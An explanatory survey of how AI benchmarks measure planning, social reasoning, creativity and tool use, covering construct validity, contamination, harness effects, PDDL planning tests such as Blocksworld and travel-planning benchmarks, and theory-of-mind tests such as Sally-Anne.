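# Measuring planning, social reasoning, creativity and tool use in AI systems

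## The four abilities and what makes a test of them sound

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system. Researchers test both for abilities that psychologists have long studied in people, including planning, social reasoning, creativity and tool use. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

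Planning is the ability to work out a sequence of future actions that will reach a goal. For example, a cook with one oven and guests coming at eight has to decide which dish goes in first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, describes planning as building and pruning a decision tree, in which the planner lays out possible next steps and drops the ones that don't lead to the goal.

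Social reasoning centres on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to predict what they will do. For example, someone who knows that a meeting has moved and that a colleague has not read the message about it expects the colleague to go to the old room. Burnell and colleagues use the wider term "social cognition", which also includes interpreting tone of voice, following norms and negotiating.

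Creativity is harder to define. It is often described as the ability to produce something both new and good, such as an original wedding toast that makes the room laugh. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their list of ten mental faculties. They argue that quality is subjective and differs from field to field, and that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They would rather test components of creativity, such as the ability to come up with many distinct ideas.

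Agentic tool use means pursuing a goal over many steps by operating external systems. To change a customer's flight, for example, an AI system has to look up the booking, check the fare rules, find a seat and charge the card, and it has to stop if the rules forbid the change. This also involves planning, and social reasoning if the customer is on the phone. The four abilities overlap in nearly all real work, which is one reason they are hard to measure separately.

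Another reason is that nobody can observe these abilities directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI tests with rulers and scales, which measure something with a definite metric. Planning has no such metric. A model that writes a good cooking schedule may have planned it or reproduced one from a recipe site, and a model that writes a bad one may have planned well but garbled the format. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, meaning something a test is meant to measure but can measure only through behaviour. Construct validity is how far a test score is evidence about the construct. Strictly speaking, it applies to the interpretation of a score more than to the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

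### From an ability to a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), benchmark makers define an ability, choose a task to represent it, score the task with a metric, and then use the score to make a claim about the ability. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one.

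Suppose a team wants to support the claim that a model can plan. It writes 300 puzzles in which one van must reach several addresses, each within a time window, and reports that the model solved 80% of them.

Problems with a test can start with how it defines the ability. Under the definition above, planning ends once the sequence of actions exists. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, uses a broader definition. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, joins planning to execution in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and includes correcting course as new information appears. A model could be excellent at planning in the narrow sense and poor at it in the broader sense, and the van puzzles would not reveal this because no road ever closes in them. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and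 colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loose background concept ("planning") from a systematised one, which spells out what counts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues think that AI researchers tend to skip the systematised concept and go straight from the loose one to the test.

The task of solving the van puzzles requires reading and arithmetic as well as planning, so a low score has several possible causes. The choice of puzzles also limits what a score can predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the sums easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles large numbers. Similarly, if every van puzzle has five stops, the score does not predict how a model handles fifty.

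Scoring can go wrong even when the puzzles are good. Many routes may satisfy the same time windows, but exact matching against one stored route marks the others wrong. Partial credit makes the opposite error by giving most of the marks to a plan that fails, such as a route that gets four deliveries right but makes the fifth impossible.

The last thing to check is the claim made from the result. "The model solves 80% of puzzles like these" is a claim about a criterion, which is Salaudeen and colleagues' term for something directly measurable. "The model can plan" is a claim about a construct. "The model could run our delivery office" is about a different criterion, and reaching it from the puzzle score by way of "it can plan" takes two inferences. Salaudeen and colleagues require more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. They would not discard a benchmark just because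 it fails to support the most ambitious claim made from it. This seems right, because a score on van puzzles is still good evidence about van puzzles.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists have split the question "does this test measure what it should?" into more tractable ones, and AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary.

A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability it is meant to measure. A test of theory of mind that consists only of stories about mistaken beliefs leaves out desires and emotions. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, for example if agents that score well on simulated airline bookings also make fewer mistakes at a real airline. Anthropic has presented scores on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, under the label of agentic tool use. How well that label is justified depends on the evidence that τ-bench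 scores predict performance outside the simulation.

Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same thing. If two creativity tests rank the same twenty models in unrelated orders, at least one of them is probably not measuring creativity, or the two define it differently. Discriminant validity requires that a test not agree too closely with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a clear failure of discriminant validity. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because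 it reasons badly.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is hopeful about these problems. He argues that people care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than its score on any one benchmark, and that by the law of large numbers, using many flawed benchmarks should improve the estimate of that ability. This works only to the extent that the flaws are independent. For example, averaging ten multiple-choice tests does not remove an error caused by the multiple-choice format. Results from Desai and colleagues suggest that flaws are often shared, since a common scoring format had about twice the weight of a common concept in explaining why two benchmarks rank models alike.

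Reliability is a separate matter. It is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result or, for an agent, how consistently it performs. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable but inaccurate. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model given identical instructions may move the flight correctly on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can differ wildly between repetitions, especially on complex tasks with many steps. Researchers have built measures of consistency, but many published comparisons still rely on few repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* noted in October 2026 that nobody had yet measured whether changing the software around a model changes its score more than rerunning the same test does.

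### Contamination, the harness and human baselines

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. If someone posts the van puzzles online with solutions, a later model may recall the routes instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test items get into training data. Text that developers collect from the web may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Practice questions used in later training may resemble the test. Some developers also add test items deliberately to climb a leaderboard. Filters that search for identical strings miss paraphrases.

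GSM8K probably suffered from this. Bean and colleagues note that models' scores dropped significantly when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Keeping a test private helps, though *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even restricted test sets can leak indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem is getting worse, with a sharp rise within about a month that extended from the later stages of training to the base models.

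The harness is the software around a model in a test: its instructions, tools, memory and limits. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress how much it controls, including what the model sees at each step and when to retry or stop. Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, the same model reached 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How Two Settings Tripled Our ARC-AGI-3 Scores* had attributed the poor performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to a harness that discarded its reasoning.

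ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores because one measures models under a common interface and the other measures a model equipped as its maker intended. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people use, but they acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. This is a problem for claims about planning, because a harness that keeps track of past moves does some of the work that a planner without one would have to do itself.

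A human baseline is the scores of a described group of people on the same tasks. Without one, a reader can't tell whether solving 80% of the puzzles is far below or far above what people achieve. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, with the harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than that median on 96.0% of levels. Because the median excludes people who gave up on a level, it is probably a harder standard than the average person's performance.

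Researchers neglect the "described" part of the definition. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Current practice falls short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and found a human baseline in 49. Only one of the 101 stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

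### The review of 445 benchmarks

The systematic review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" cut these to 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened the articles for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered the same questions about how its makers had defined the ability, picked the tasks, scored the answers and argued for their conclusions.

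Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that only about two benchmarks in five began with a definition that most researchers would accept.

In the review, 53.4% of the articles gave evidence for construct validity. This count is generous because it includes any argument for validity, whatever its quality, even a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is perhaps the review's most damaging finding. Error bars are easier to produce than a theory of planning, and without them a reader cannot tell whether a model is better or scored higher by chance.

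Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% included tasks that their makers had constructed, such as fictional conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. Exact matching was the most common metric, used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of benchmarks. Language models graded answers in 17.1%, and people graded them in 13.0%.

The review has limits. For the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The sample ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it shows academic practice just before agents became the main thing to test. A benchmark with a weak justification can also still be valid. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but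 question its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

### What to trust

Researchers who accept all of these standards still disagree about which kind of evidence to trust most. Some prefer programs that check answers, such as whether a route delivers every parcel on time. These programs give the same verdict every time, but they limit the test to problems with checkable solutions. Others prefer tests that psychologists made for people, which come with decades of theory and human scores. However, these tests may not measure the same ability in an AI system. The evidence that a story about a mistaken belief measures theory of mind comes from human subjects, few of whom had already read the story and its answer, whereas an AI system may have seen both in training.

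Many researchers see no substitute for human judges of creativity, because whether a toast is funny depends on what people laugh at. They accept the expense and the disagreement between judges. Other researchers prefer to give an agent a job that somebody would pay for and check whether the result is usable. Such a test supports claims about real work more directly, but its failures are hard to diagnose, since a botched job may come from poor planning, clumsy tool use or a bad harness. Burnell and colleagues propose testing abilities separately and combining the results into a profile of strengths and weaknesses, while also testing whole systems at work. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they concede that the link between scores on separate abilities and performance in real work still needs empirical proof.

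## Planning: the case for tests whose answers a program can check

Researchers in automated planning, a field decades older than language models, prefer to test planning on formally described problems. They write down what is true at the start, what has to be true at the end and what each available action does. Any sequence of actions that gets from the start to the end counts as a solution, and a program can check whether a given sequence is one.

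Tests that a program can check are useful because a plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that the usual alternatives can miss this. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent broke a rule while reaching the goal. A model judge, a language model that grades another's output, tends to be lenient and is sensitive to how the question is framed.

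### How a program checks a plan

Most planning researchers write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each problem into a domain and a task. The domain defines which facts can be true of the objects and which actions exist. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The task lists the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start (the initial state) and the facts that must be true at the end (the goal).

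The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions: pick-up lifts a block off the table, put-down returns it there, unstack lifts a block off another block, and stack sets it on one. In PDDL, pick-up looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
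               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Suppose that A stands on B, that B and C stand on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The initial state consists of six facts: (on A B), (on-table B), (on-table C), (clear A), (clear C) and (handempty), where "clear" means that nothing is on top. The goal consists of (on A B) and (on B C). The fact (on A B) is already true, but every plan has to undo it for a while, because B can't move with A on top. The shortest plan takes six actions:

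1. unstack A from B
2. put-down A
3. pick-up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick-up A
6. stack A on B

VAL, the standard checking program, keeps a list of the facts that are currently true and works through the plan one action at a time. Unstacking A from B requires (on A B), (clear A) and (handempty). All three are on the list, so VAL removes them and adds (holding A) and (clear B). After the sixth action, both goal facts are on the list, so VAL accepts the plan.

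A plan that starts by picking up B fails at the first step. The action requires (clear B), (on-table B) and (handempty), but (clear B) is not on the list because A is on B. VAL rejects the whole plan, even if the later steps look sensible. It accepts any valid plan, including a clumsy one that first lifts C and puts it down again.

The usual score is coverage, the number of tasks for which a system produces a valid plan. Using it would solve both marking problems with the van puzzles. A valid route would count even if it differed from the stored one, and a route that made the fifth delivery impossible would not count.

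Coverage doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. ACPBench, which Harsha Kokel and colleagues published in 2025, therefore tests the parts separately. Some of its questions concern single actions, such as whether the hand can pick up B at the start, or which facts hold once A is off B. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any of them leads to a given state. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that reasoning about single actions and reasoning about the whole space of states are distinct abilities in language models, although modern planning programs combine them in one search. If so, two models with the same coverage may fail for different reasons.

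### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, applied this method to language models. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests, and the team concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Newer models did better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) compared ten of them on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

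That result could have reflected either a modest ability to plan or familiarity with the problem. Blocksworld is a textbook example, and its action names carry ordinary meanings, so a model might do fairly well by reproducing familiar sequences. PlanBench therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces the wording, in which picking up a block becomes "Attack" and requires "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" in place of clear, on the table and hand empty. The bad plan above would start with "Attack B", and the checker would reject it because "Province B" is false. The names don't affect a classical planner (a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules), but the language models did much worse with them, and none of the ten reached 5%.

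Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models approximately retrieve plausible plans instead of working them out. In a 2024 position paper, they concluded that the models can't plan but can help a system that checks their suggestions. This was a reasonable conclusion given the evidence at the time.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the problems by changing the words. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that the published disguise might have leaked into the training data, so they made another from random strings, and the score fell to 37.3%. They also changed the prompt format, so the drop doesn't show that the original disguise had leaked.

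o1-preview did even worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks that each needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds each.

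### Gemini 3.1 Pro against the classical planners

Within the next two years, new results overturned the conclusion that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems, and they added newer models in a 2026 version. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs held since 1998 (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, *Planner Museum*). For each domain they generated 45 new tasks, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in the PlanBench set.

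Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solved 245 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. The table breaks down Gemini 3.1 Pro's results by domain, with the best of the three planners for comparison.

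| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | Model recognised the disguised domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches around allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 | no |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
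| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 34 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 | no |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |

The planners still win in Miconic, Sokoban, Transport (on plain names) and Rovers, where the gap is more than two to one. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where a solution repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The best model's overall lead is only 11 tasks in 360, with one attempt per task, so a rerun could plausibly reverse the order. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would also solve 253 tasks, more than the model's 245. The evidence that models have improved enormously is much stronger, because no rerun would raise GPT-4.1's score from 20 to 245.

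The last column of the table helps in interpreting the disguised scores. Google lets users read the model's reasoning, which shows that in four domains Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly worked out from the structure alone which puzzle it was facing. It could then draw on whatever it had learned about, say, Sokoban. Yet with the disguise it lost a net seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recall were raising the disguised score, the model should have lost fewer tasks in the recognised domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore seems able to plan with meaningless symbols, and recognising the puzzle seems to help it little.

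Names still affect how well many models plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates of Blocksworld step by step, which leaves every solution unchanged. The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with complete renaming. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false.

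The planners' clearest advantage is how little computing they need. They often finish within seconds and need 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the plain tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Jendrik Seipp, one of the three authors, argued in an invited talk that using a language model as the planner is rarely the best choice, and that having it write parts of a planner is faster and cheaper. He gave the talk in June 2026 at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning.

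Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, so its result of 245 probably underestimates what language models can now do. Some recent work has followed Seipp's advice and had newer models write planners, so it is weaker evidence of how well the models themselves plan.

### Long plans, shortest plans and guarantees

Some researchers think that models still break down on long plans. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all got worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and Monti and colleagues suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

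Their own analysis suggests that the model loses count. The corridor appears as a row of identical characters, and the model has to output exactly the right number of moves, so an answer that is off by one scores zero. If a model has a small chance *p* of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length *n* is roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that gives 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. Monti and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so that it only had to describe the corridor in PDDL. Accuracy improved only modestly, because the descriptions often got the corridor's size wrong. Since the failures continued when another program did the planning, they are hard to blame on planning. A similar question arises in a dispute over puzzles that Apple researchers gave to reasoning models.

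Twenty-five moves is not a general limit either. Corrêa and colleagues report many valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for a lift problem. Monti and colleagues treat their corridors mainly as a sanity check and warn that the results may not transfer to richer problems.

A more serious objection is that language models don't guarantee that their plans are valid or as short as possible. A classical planner returns only valid plans, and some planners also prove that no shorter plan exists. Running VAL on a language model's output lets anyone discard the invalid plans, but VAL can't determine whether a valid plan is the shortest.

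Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at this for Gemini 3 Pro. They built Blocksworld problems in which each block needed for the final tower sits in a different stack, so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

shortest plan = 2 × (number of blocks covering the needed ones) + 2 × (number of needed blocks − 1)

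Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each needed block except the bottom one takes two actions to stack. With four needed blocks, each under three others, the answer is 24 + 6 = 30.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write that models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision", but their detailed results are weaker. In the series that adds more and more needed blocks, Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid plan for about 58% of problems and a shortest plan for 21%, so little more than a third of its valid plans were as short as possible. When two needed blocks shared a stack, which makes the order of moves matter more, it found a shortest plan for 10%. Bohnet and colleagues also ran two classical planners. The one that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. LAMA, which accepts any valid plan, worked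 well until about 25 blocks were needed, then failed or returned increasingly inefficient plans. Gemini 3 Pro also found shortest plans when the blocks were recast as an abstract graph, which is further evidence against simple recall, though in the same series it began to fail earlier.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gets the guarantee differently, using A\*, a search method that explores the most promising states first. A\* judges states using a heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain. If the estimate is never too high, A\* is certain to return a shortest plan. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a mathematical proof that it never overestimates, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof.

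For the lift domain, the model's heuristic is 2*W* + *R* + *F*. *W* is the number of passengers still waiting, each of whom has to board and get off. *R* is the number already aboard, who only have to get off. *F* is the number of other floors the lift must visit. With two people waiting, one aboard and three floors to visit, the estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. No action can lower the estimate by more than one, so no plan from here can be shorter than eight steps.

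GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a verified proof for all thirteen domains that Pereira and colleagues tried, including three that had never been public. The resulting planner found shortest plans for 281 of 900 tasks from the 2023 competition, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the best existing planner of this kind. This largely answers the objection about guarantees for anyone who wants good plans. It measures planning less directly, because A\* does the searching and the model contributes the programming and proof.

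### Facts to look up and wishes to guess

PDDL problems also leave out much of what makes planning hard for people. The file contains every relevant fact, every action works as described, and the goal is stated exactly. Someone planning a family holiday has to find out which trains run, guess that the grandparents won't want to change trains three times, and start again if the hotel is full.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues move closer to such conditions while keeping the checker. They describe 50 tasks in plain English and keep the PDDL version hidden, using it only for scoring. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the whole plan in advance. When agents had to act step by step through tools, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent could have read the description,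 written the whole plan and then carried it out. Instead, most agents acted without checking the current state. Agents also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. The four models included old and small ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these results are weak evidence about the best current agents.

In TravelPlanner, an agent searches databases of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary of several days. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) lists the measures, which are whether the agent delivers a plan at all, whether the plan makes practical sense, whether it meets hard constraints such as the budget, and a final pass rate that counts only plans that do all three. An early agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6%. That figure is out of date, but published comparisons can lag far behind the models. *LLM-based Personalized Travel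 Planner*, from November 2026, uses a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for its baselines.

Valmeekam and colleagues object that these benchmarks mostly test scheduling, which means allocating limited time and money. In classical planning, each action changes which actions are possible next, and the problems are mathematically harder. They are right about the mathematics, but people who want a model to plan their trip are asking for scheduling, so a test of it is useful to them whether or not it is called planning.

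*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a harder successor with 120 travel tasks, in Chinese and English versions, and 120 shopping tasks. Each travel task has about 7,700 database records and requires a schedule accurate to the minute, with costs. The agent discovers some constraints only by looking things up, such as a museum being closed on the planned day. In the shopping tasks, discount rules can make a cart of more expensive items the cheapest overall. Code scores the answers, but a language model first converts travel itineraries into a fixed format, so the travel check isn't purely mechanical. A plan counts as correct only if every part is right, because one missed train or a broken budget can ruin a trip.

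The leaderboard of March 2026 on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page has Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 58.9% of plans fully correct across travel and shopping, and GPT-5.2 second with 48.2%. The travel scores show how much depends on demanding a perfect plan:

| Model (travel tasks, March 2026) | Average practicality score | Plans meeting all the user's requests | Plans fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
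| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on both partial measures but far lower on complete plans, probably because its errors were spread thinly over many itineraries while Claude's were concentrated in fewer. A benchmark that reported only average scores would have ranked GPT-5.2 higher, even though travellers need the whole plan to be right. Scores also depend on the accuracy of the answer key. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% to 61.4% after Qwen revised several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in the key in March.

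In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to have a program check whether travel plans meet wishes the user hasn't stated. The 800 tasks use invented but consistent data on flights, hotels, attractions and car rentals. For the 267 tasks that are provably impossible, an agent must refuse and give the correct reason. The scoring program gives full marks to a reference answer for every task, so a perfect score is attainable. In July 2026, the best of 15 agents, built on GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%.

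Nearly all of GPT-5.6's failures came from unstated needs. It met them in 46.3% of the tasks that had any, and passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. The program can score unstated needs only because Qi and colleagues decided them in advance, using a table that lists the facilities each type of traveller requires, such as "elderly travelers" or those "with children". An agent that makes a different but sensible guess about what an elderly traveller needs will fail. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on how reasonable the table is.

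Other needs are harder to put in a table. *Trip+* (2026) reports that valid itineraries from Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably handled dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 99% of them had pacing problems, such as overfull days or too little rest. The benchmark detects these problems partly by using simulated travellers.

DeepPlanning and TREK also fix the request at the start, so neither tests what an agent does when the traveller's wishes change. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2026) introduces TravelBench, which uses multi-turn conversations where preferences may be only implied. It also tests whether a model recognises what it can't do, and it stores real tool results so that every model works with the same information. According to Qi and colleagues, however, a language model grades the conversations, so TravelBench relies on the kind of judge that formal checking was meant to avoid.

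## Social reasoning: the case for giving models tests made for people

No program can check a guess about what somebody believes the way VAL checks a plan. Many researchers instead give language models the kinds of short stories that psychologists have used since the 1980s, with questions about a character's beliefs that have definite right answers. They then compare the models' scores with people's.

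### Where Sally will look

The best-known story is the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and has a false belief about where the marble is. Very young children tend to say the box, where they know the marble is, but most children answer correctly by the age of four or five.

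As controls, researchers also ask the child where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets either wrong has lost track of events, so a wrong answer about Sally reveals little about theory of mind. Right answers need a control too, because anyone who assumes that characters in such stories are always mistaken would also say "the basket". Researchers therefore add true-belief versions, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so she should look in the box.

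A second-order question is about what one person believes about another person's belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket. Higher-order questions add more layers. Some researchers also count the reader's own thought as a layer, which makes even the original question about Sally second-order.

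### Kosinski, Ullman and the bag of popcorn

The debate about language models grew quickly after *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the original tasks, which were of two kinds. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away, so John should still believe the cat is in the basket. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

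Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to these two stories. Each change should have altered the correct answer, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave the original one.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
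| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on wording. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate when completing a sentence about what Sam believes, but popcorn when the sentence was about what she loves eating. An accidental double space in the story reversed the second result.

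Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, even though its average is 99%. He would remain sceptical of a model that passed, because people draw conclusions about a mind from what they know about how it works as well as from its answers. He thinks the tests can be valid for children without being valid for language models.

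Kosinski responded to the criticism by making the test much harder. The final version has 40 tasks, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed version of all four, with two questions per story. A model has to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve a task. Random guessing between two answers per question would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 (June 2023) still solved 75% of the tasks.

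Kosinski compares this with the performance of six-year-olds, using an analysis of 178 earlier studies. The children's tests used different stories and usually more lenient marking, so the comparison is loose. The drop from 60% to 20% is more useful because it shows that a false-belief test without true-belief controls can greatly overstate what a model can do.

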